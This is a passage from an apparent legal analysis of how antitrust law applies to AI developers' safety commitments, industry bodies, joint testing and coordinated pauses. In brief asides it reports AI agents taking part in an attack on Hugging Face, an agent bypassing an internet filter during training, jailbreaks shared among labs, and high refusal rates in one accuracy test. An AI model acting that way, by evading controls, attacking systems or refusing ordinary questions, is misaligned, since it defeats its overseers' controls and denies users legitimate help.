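The thresholds could also converge over time. The signatories promised to take account of emerging best practice and international standards, and they publish their frameworks, so each can see which risks the others consider intolerable. Copying a rival's published threshold is lawful, but agreeing on one directly with the rival may not be.

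Governments went further than the companies at the same summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. If they enacted a threshold into law, the restraint would be a legal requirement, as it would be under a moratorium passed by Congress.

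### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. A code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

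Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and measures that went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Refusing to sign the voluntary code does not exempt Meta from the AI Act, which requires most of what the code covers. Signatories can point to the code as evidence that they comply, and the Commission said it would focus on checking whether they follow it. A company that has not signed must show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

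The safety chapter resembles the Seoul promise. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead with developing or selling a model only if the model meets them. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. The main difference is that the signatory must send its framework and risk assessments to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more evidence and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. A developer that chose an unreasonably high risk threshold would have to defend it to the regulator, but it would still have no agreement with its competitors about timing.

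### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 contains less about pace. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

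Each signatory promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the Accord has no penalties. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles.

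The Accord's signatories promised nothing about training speed, release dates or capability thresholds. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord also states, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That wording would help the companies under antitrust law because it leaves decisions with each of them.

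Another clause raises more legal concern because the companies, which are rivals, agreed to meet regularly under a president's name to establish standards and best practices for safety. Neither the Seoul text nor the 2023 commitments set up such meetings.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a separate, voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release, according to PPC Land. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August at which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies tried to clear up confusion about the rules. Such a review may well delay a release, but each company submits its own model to the government, so the delay does not depend on a promise to a competitor.

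### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats, and scores all sixteen signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

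The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper elsewhere gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company had reported what its models could do, but companies presumably had a marketing reason to do this anyway.

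A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not necessarily mean that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Other scores may be too generous. The average for watermarking and similar labels was 92.2%, but half of the sixteen companies made no audio or image models and met those indicators by default.

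It is also hard to know whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies, but the members were among the largest developers and already had the most reason to do this work. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done differently six months after making a commitment. They blame part of the problem on vague wording, and ask what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy or the protection of children. No company had promised a delay, so none of the 30 indicators measures one.

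Evidence on the Seoul promises is weaker. The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and several missed the deadline. The nonprofit SaferAI later graded the twelve published frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores, published in December 2025, ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI found that the companies generally had not specified capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and a promise to stop at an unspecified threshold means little. SaferAI graded only the documents, so a company with a poor framework might still behave cautiously.

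A dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how difficult these promises are to police. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing the model in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The dispute was partly about whether an experimental release counted as deployment, and the signatories had given nobody the power to decide.

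No signatory appears to have cited the Seoul promise as its reason for abandoning a model. This might be because safeguards have always been adequate, or because companies have set or interpreted their thresholds to avoid stopping, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

### What makes a promise binding

Contract law is unlikely to make these commitments enforceable. In the United States, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and the government gave these companies little. A court can sometimes enforce a promise without such an exchange if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. But a member of the public would struggle to show reasonable reliance on a general promise of responsible development, especially one in a document called voluntary. A government that wanted enforceable terms could write them into its contracts to buy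 AI services.

Consumer protection law is a more promising basis for enforcement. Four days after the 2023 ceremony, a law-firm article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could already enforce the commitments. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise, even one that nobody required it to make. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary program for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. State authorities have nearly identical powers. The article concedes that much of the commitments' wording is vague, but argues that some promises, such as internal and external testing, are specific enough to enforce.

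Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) sets out the three-part test that the FTC would have to satisfy. There must be a representation, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must be material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer does.

If a developer advertised its safety framework and then released a model that exceeded the framework's threshold in the developer's own tests, the representation would be easy to prove, and a reader of the framework would probably be misled. Materiality would be harder to prove, because few people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot have read its developer's safety framework, though a hospital or a bank might have read it before buying. The case would be weaker still if the framework left the developer to judge whether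 its safeguards were adequate.

The First Amendment may also be an obstacle. TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) objects to an FTC proposal about bias in AI outputs on the ground that the agency has traditionally policed commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection. A developer could adapt this objection to voluntary commitments by arguing that its statement at the White House about the future of AI was political speech rather than advertising. The same promise repeated on a sales page would be easier for the FTC to challenge.

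Even a successful case would do little to control the pace of development, because the FTC would be punishing a company for not doing what it said it would. A developer could avoid this by slowing down, or by openly withdrawing the promise before its next release. The FTC's power therefore encourages companies to make honest promises, and perhaps fewer and vaguer ones.

The FTC does not seem to have enforced any of these AI commitments yet. Its recent AI cases concern false claims about what products can do, and it has avoided broad restrictions on tools that somebody might misuse, according to Holland & Knight (2026). But the day after the Accord, news broke that the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had attended the White House meeting, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC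 investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC then subpoenaed documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If investigators find that a company misdescribed its safeguards, its promises to governments could become evidence against it.

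A statute can make a promise binding more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework much like the one promised at Seoul. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the law does not set a common pace for AI development.

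### Official approval and the oil companies

Companies may take a government's invitation to make promises as permission to act together. The Supreme Court addressed a similar belief in *Socony-Vacuum*, the 1940 case on the per se rule.

In the early 1930s, new oil fields, especially in East Texas, flooded the American market with oil. Small refiners without storage tanks had to sell their gasoline at any price they could get, which pulled down prices elsewhere. To help industries out of the Depression, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1933, which let companies follow an approved industry code without antitrust liability. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, administered the code for oil, and in 1934 he asked a committee led by an executive of Socony-Vacuum to help stabilise prices.

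The major oil companies then organised buying programs. Each chose one or more small refiners, known in the industry as "dancing partners", and bought their surplus gasoline so that it would not depress the market. The companies did not obtain the formal approval that the Recovery Act required for immunity. The Act lapsed in 1935 after the Supreme Court struck down its system of industry codes, but the buying continued. In 1936 the Justice Department, part of the same administration as Ickes, obtained criminal indictments. A jury convicted the companies and several of their executives.

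The oil companies argued that federal officials had known about the programs and gone along with them. Justice William Douglas answered that officials may have "known of those programs and winked at them or tacitly approved them", but that this gave no immunity. Congress had specified how to obtain immunity, and the companies had not followed that procedure. He reasoned that if informal approval were enough, people without authority from Congress would control national policy on competition. The Court added that Congress could have pursued the same goal by the same methods, but that private companies could not do so without its permission.

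### A common pace under the Accord

The Accord's regular meetings would be an obvious place for its signatories to discuss slowing down. They might agree not to train any model above a certain level of capability until an outside auditor has certified its predecessor. They could call this a safety best practice, and officials at the meeting might praise it.

*Socony-Vacuum* implies that the praise would not protect the signatories. The Accord covers controls and audits, and no statute lets the officials who run it approve a joint limit on development. In one respect the signatories would be in a worse position than the oil companies, which could have sought immunity under a law before 1935.

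The President's signature on the Accord is unlikely to put the signatories in a better legal position than the oil companies, which relied on a cabinet secretary and his staff. The Court's reasoning depended on what Congress had authorised, and a president cannot waive the Sherman Act by signing such a document. Trump also did not approve a slowdown when he signed.

Official encouragement could still help in a criminal case. Courts have sometimes barred punishment when a responsible official had told the defendant that the conduct was legal. But the companies would need an assurance about the law, which the Accord does not contain, and the defence would not stop a customer from suing for treble damages.

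It would also make a prosecution less likely while the same officials remained in office, though the oil companies were prosecuted before the presidency changed hands. The government generally has five years from the end of a conspiracy to bring criminal antitrust charges, so a later administration could still prosecute. If the signatories agreed on a common pace in January 2027 and gave it up a year later, prosecutors could charge them until January 2033, four years after Trump's term ends.

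Without immunity, the signatories could still ask a court to apply the rule of reason, like the laboratories in the April 2023 example. Holland & Knight recommends that companies considering pacing engage with government, and that engagement would have some value here as evidence of the companies' aims.

The signatories can avoid most of this risk by limiting what they agree on. They could use the meetings to agree on how an auditor should test for hacking ability, then let each company decide what to do with its results. Each could also tell the government separately that it will hold back any model that fails. Several models might be late as a result, but no company would have promised another to delay. The risk returns if a company makes its promise conditional on the others making theirs, as a developer afraid of falling behind would want to do.

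## Industry bodies, joint testing and shared standards

AI developers have worked together on safety since 2016, mainly by funding research, exchanging warnings and writing recommendations. None of these projects has set a common limit on how fast members may develop or release models, which is largely why competition authorities have not intervened.

| Project | What the companies share | What they keep to themselves | Has it limited development? |
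|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Research and published recommendations | Models, test results and release plans | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Research money, and warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Anything outside those categories | No common limit, though each member must be able to delay its own models |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation, 2025 | Access to released models, and the results | Unreleased models | No |
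| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned in 2026 | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | None announced |

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, in September 2016. Apple and OpenAI joined in January 2017, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, took a seat on the board. Universities, charities and news organisations also joined, so its membership is much broader than a trade association's.

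The Partnership on AI mostly publishes research and recommendations. It came closest to addressing the pace of development in October 2023, when it published voluntary guidelines recommending staged releases and restricted access for the most capable models. The digital rights group Access Now had left three years earlier because it had not seen the Partnership change how its corporate members behaved. That is a serious criticism of a safety organisation, but having so little influence over its members' products also means the Partnership carries very little antitrust risk.

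### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is smaller and consists only of developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. SpaceXAI is not a member. According to its *Our mission*, member fees fund the Forum, and it does not lobby. Its revenue was about $3 million in the 2025 financial year, a small sum for companies of this size.

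The Forum also runs the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a first round of $4 million for 12 recipients and a second of more than $5.2 million for 11. One grant helped produce the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Any developer can run the test, but developers are not required to act on the score.

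In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026. By then members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security vulnerabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, includes a plan to try sharing information with developers outside the Forum. The Forum has also started work on nuclear risks.

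The "capabilities of concern" are the most commercially sensitive category. A warning that a new model can break into well-defended networks helps everyone's security staff, but rivals also learn from it how far the developer has progressed. Outsiders cannot tell how much the members disclose about these capabilities, or how early.

The Frontier Model Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but it does not appear to have published the policy behind that claim. Its website lists a privacy policy and terms of use, but no antitrust policy. Trade associations often publish one, typically listing subjects that members may not discuss, such as prices and launch plans. The Forum may well have an internal version, since members' lawyers helped write the 2025 agreement.

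The Forum has never told its members to slow down. A 2024 version of its *Membership* page required each company to have a safety review that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", but left the decision to that company. In May 2025 the Forum went a little further and described an emerging industry consensus on a "core biosafety threshold", the level of biological ability at which a model may need more tests or stronger safeguards. If all six members adopted it, they would consider extra precautions at about the same point, but would not have promised to stop there.

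### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other could examine how the models themselves behaved.

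The results showed customers weaknesses that neither company had much reason to advertise in its own models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning an attack, although o3 did well. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

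Both companies tested only models that were already available to the public, so the exercise could not have delayed any model it covered. Both had released newer models by the time the results came out. Neither company promised to withhold a model that did badly.

### A planned standards authority

In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a more ambitious body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Li Jia's summary of that report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the body would probably support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments.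 The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the planned authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry runs to police its own brokers. The comparison omits that FINRA works under a federal statute and that the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. Courts have sometimes exempted securities rules from antitrust law because of that supervision. A private AI authority without government oversight could not claim an exemption on the same grounds.

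Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

### Why the law is usually lenient

Joint research and common standards can give customers something better than the companies would produce separately. If six laboratories each pay for their own virology test, the result will probably be six mediocre tests. One good shared test costs less and lets a hospital choosing between two models compare their scores. Courts therefore normally apply the rule of reason to joint research and standard-setting. As long as each company still decides for itself what to build and when to sell it, a plaintiff will struggle to show substantial harm to competition.

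Courts judge exchanges of information in much the same way. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanges of information between competitors, even about prices, do not necessarily harm competition and sometimes make a market more efficient. The danger is that the information helps them avoid competing. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a suit to proceed against 14 oil and petrochemical companies that had exchanged details of staff pay. The court looked at how concentrated the market was and whether the information was current, specific and unavailable to the public.

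By that standard, sharing a jailbreak is fairly low-risk because it reveals nothing about a company's plans. Sharing the expected launch date of a company's next model with its rivals would be much riskier, because the date is current, specific and secret, and only a handful of companies compete at the frontier.

### What the cooperation statute protects

In 1984 Congress gave joint research some extra protection under antitrust law. It extended the statute to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and to standards bodies in 2004. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, naming themselves and describing their aims, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of treble damages.

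The Act covers experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks the Act would probably protect laboratories that design attack tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. But he notes that the Act's guarantee applies to people making or performing a contract, so an informal arrangement might not qualify.

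A joint venture loses this protection for several kinds of conduct:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices, marketing or distribution that the venture does not reasonably need;
- dividing a market between competitors;
- restricting how a member markets, distributes or provides its products, with some exceptions for what the venture itself makes;
- restricting a member's other research, unless the venture reasonably needs this to protect confidential information.

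The last two matter most for pacing, because a promise to delay a release restricts distribution and a promise to stop training more capable models restricts other research. Conduct outside the Act is not automatically illegal, but the companies lose the limit on damages and the guarantee that courts will apply the rule of reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore describes the Act's protection as partial.

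To qualify for the Act's protection, a standards body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. Three companies working among themselves would not easily meet these requirements. Even when a body qualifies, the Act protects the body rather than the companies that take part in it, so OpenAI could still owe treble damages over a standard when the body that wrote it owed only single damages.

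### How rivals captured safety standards

A safety standard can also harm competition by keeping a rival's product out. The Supreme Court has dealt with two notorious examples.

The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 Indian Head, a manufacturer, proposed that the code approve plastic as well as steel for conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring. An expert panel supported the proposal. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies then recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses, and had them vote against plastic at the annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

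In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied Tube claimed petitioning immunity because governments would probably adopt whatever the association decided. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. The association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake, and Indian Head had lost sales because the market itself relied on the code. Justice William Brennan wrote that agreement on a standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". He accepted that safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

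*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved only a few people. Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that shut off a boiler when the water ran low. In 1971 it won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. One of McDonnell & Miller's executives was also vice-chairman of the engineering society's boiler subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then drafted the society's answer, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers.

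The Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing, because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. An AI standards body could face the same liability, since most people who understand frontier models well enough to write the tests work for the companies that make them.

Suppose the planned AI authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. This would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Meta and several Chinese companies have released such models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from models that customers can use only through the developer. The requirement might be justified on its merits, but a court would want to know who voted for it, what evidence they had, and whether the developers of open models had a fair hearing. According to Li, some people in the industry already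 worry that the authority will become a barrier to entry.

An antitrust expert who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another respondent thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Both can be right, because whether a standard is anticompetitive depends largely on how the organisation reaches its decisions.

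Companies can also exclude rivals by limiting who receives safety help. Madhavi Singh, writing for ProMarket, sees this danger in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Mythos model to find and repair security flaws. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could do the same. Singh thinks a court might treat the project as a collective refusal to deal with outsiders. The argument seems weaker if Anthropic alone chose the participants than if the members decided together whom to leave out, because a company may usually choose its own customers.

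### From a warning to a common release date

Suppose Anthropic finds a string of text that makes Claude ignore its safeguards, and the same string works on Google's Gemini. Anthropic tells Google, and Google fixes the flaw. The legal risk is very low because both products improve and neither company learns anything about the other's plans or gives up any freedom. The information is also close to the technical warnings covered by the 2014 policy statement on cyber threats. The risk would rise slightly if Anthropic mentioned that it had found the flaw in a model due for release in March.

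Suppose Anthropic next gives Google the test it uses to check whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The legal risk remains low if Google runs the test privately. If the companies also exchange scores for their unreleased models, each learns how quickly the other is advancing. They can reduce this problem by sending the scores only to safety staff who have no say in product plans, or by having an outside evaluator run the test and report to each company separately.

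The two companies then invite other developers to help improve the test, and publish it. Customers benefit because they can compare models, and companies can compete for the best score. But if the developers writing the test choose questions that happen to favour their own designs, and large customers refuse to buy a model that fails, a smaller developer could claim it was unfairly excluded, as Indian Head did. Open meetings and a right of appeal would make that claim much harder to win. At this stage, no company has agreed to delay anything.

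The risk rises most sharply when the companies agree not to sell a model that fails the test until it passes. Before this agreement, Google could release a model despite a bad score, perhaps with a warning or extra safeguards, but now it has promised Anthropic that it will not. A customer who wanted the model has to wait and can sue over the delay.

The companies would have a respectable defence. Brennan recognised that every product standard implies an agreement not to sell something, and courts do not condemn all standards. The companies would argue that buyers need a minimum level of safety, that the test is objective, and that a developer can release its model as soon as it passes. The plaintiff would answer that a standard can inform customers without binding competitors to withhold products from them. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a gas burner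 manufacturer to bring a per se claim after a trade association refused the burner its seal of approval and gas companies refused to supply gas for it. An AI developer that had voluntarily joined the agreement would have a weaker claim than that manufacturer, but its customers would not have agreed to the restriction.

Like the Accord's signatories, the companies could avoid most of this risk by letting each developer decide what to do with a model that fails. A pause that also stops rivals whose models have passed would go further than the agreement described here and would be harder to defend as a product standard.

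Finally, suppose the companies agree that nobody will release a new model before 1 June. A model that passes every test in March still has to wait, so the date is not a measure of safety. Each company also knows it can take its time without losing customers to a faster rival. A court would probably see this as a plain output restriction and might well apply the per se rule. The companies could say they needed the extra months for testing, but each could have taken those months on its own.

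### Joint testing of unreleased models

Tests of unreleased models would be more useful for safety, since the developer could still fix or withhold the model. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulatory scrutiny was "potentially" why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their tests to released models, but he offers no direct evidence, such as a statement from either company.

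The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, repeated the suggestion in comments to the Justice Department and the FTC, but relied on Felstead's article for it. ICLE's other evidence is better. It cites Anthropic's statement that clearer antitrust rules would help to determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", and Bloomberg's April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models. Both are evidence that legal uncertainty makes companies more cautious about cooperation in general. The Forum also complained in May that legal ambiguity can undermine information-sharing, though it gave no example of a member withholding a warning.

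Others think the companies exaggerate the antitrust risk. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, according to Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI seems to agree, since its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that it needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

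Felstead also concedes that most joint safety work would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. But he argues that a cautious company may avoid even a lawsuit it expects to win, which is plausible because a class action can cost millions of dollars before a court reaches the merits.

Commercial rivalry explains the choice of models at least as well. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, citing terms that forbid customers to use it to build competing products, but said that access for safety testing would continue. A company that restricts a rival's access to a released model has obvious reasons not to show that rival its next one. Government institutes and independent evaluators already test some models before release, so developers can get an outside opinion without showing a competitor anything. Clearer antitrust rules might not lead to much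 more joint testing of unreleased models, because companies would still want to protect their secrets.

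## When separate decisions become an agreement

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in August and September 2026, each time after losing control of its own agents. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, according to Holland & Knight. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on models it was preparing to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune reported the second pause in late September. An agent had bypassed an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

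That summer, Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It disclosed both decisions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026.

On these facts nobody has a Section 1 claim, because each company decided for itself. OpenAI did not ask Anthropic to stop as well, and OpenAI could start again whenever it liked. There would still be no claim if OpenAI had hoped that Anthropic would follow, or if a customer could prove that the delay cost him money. The overlap in August is not very suspicious, since both companies had their own security problems to fix.

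A pause is harder to classify when a company makes it depend on what its competitors do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made such a promise in its 2018 charter, when it was still purely a nonprofit. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it feared that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race with no time for safety. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

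OpenAI's charter alone is not an agreement between competitors, because no rival promised anything in return. Carrying out the charter's promise would probably require an agreement, however. OpenAI wrote that it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", and a plaintiff could show the court such a contract as evidence. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the promise.

Anthropic's policy on pausing development depends on its rivals' progress rather than their promises. The company used to promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic therefore has to judge how close OpenAI and Google are before it decides whether to pause. Companies in small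 markets routinely watch each other like this, and they don't need an agreement to do it.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did. That statement is closer to an offer. As Felstead observes, it came from a market leader and concerned the company's most lucrative products. A competitor reading it would learn that it might obtain Anthropic's restraint by offering its own.

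No competitor had accepted at that point, and Anthropic had only described what it expected to do. In a different sort of dispute, publishers argued that Google had an unwritten deal to send them search traffic in exchange for their content. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed their suit and wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement", according to Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*. Anthropic could make a similar argument about its June statement, though that would be harder if a rival had replied.

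### How courts infer an agreement

Competitors seldom put an illegal agreement in writing, so courts often have to infer one from how they behaved. The leading example is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). Interstate ran cinemas in Texas, and in 1934 its manager wrote to eight film distributors. He demanded that they require the cheaper cinemas that later showed their major films to charge at least 25 cents in the evening and not show the films in double bills. Each copy listed all eight as recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the demands with one another.

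The Supreme Court still found an agreement. Each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same demand. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the others, but all of them could profit if they complied together. The new terms were also a sharp break with their previous practice. The Court thought it enough that the distributors had joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". It also drew an inference against them because they had not called the executives who could have denied the agreement under oath.

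Film distributors won a similar case 15 years later. The owner of the Crest, a new suburban cinema in Baltimore, asked for first-run films, and every distributor refused. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Court upheld a jury's verdict in their favor. The distributors had long reserved first runs for downtown cinemas, which drew larger audiences, and each had good reason to turn the Crest down whatever the others did. Justice Tom Clark wrote that conscious parallelism "has not yet read conspiracy out of the Sherman Act entirely".

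Companies may even rely on each other's reactions. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can both keep their prices high because each knows that the other would match a cut. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a dispute between cigarette makers, the Court described this behaviour as "not in itself unlawful", although it can give a few companies the profits of a monopoly. By the same logic, OpenAI could notice that Anthropic had paused, conclude that it could pause too without falling behind, and do so, and Anthropic might have been counting on that. Customers would wait longer for better models, but they would have no claim under Section 1 if neither company had sought or given an assurance.

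A plaintiff must also pass an early test before demanding the defendants' emails. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They relied mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out, but also quoted Qwest's chief executive, who had said publicly that entering a neighbour's market might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right".

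The Court held that this was not enough. A complaint has to contain facts that suggest an agreement, and each phone company had plausible independent reasons to stay in its own territory. The subscribers had also left out of their complaint that the Qwest executive told reporters he did not think the business model was sustainable.

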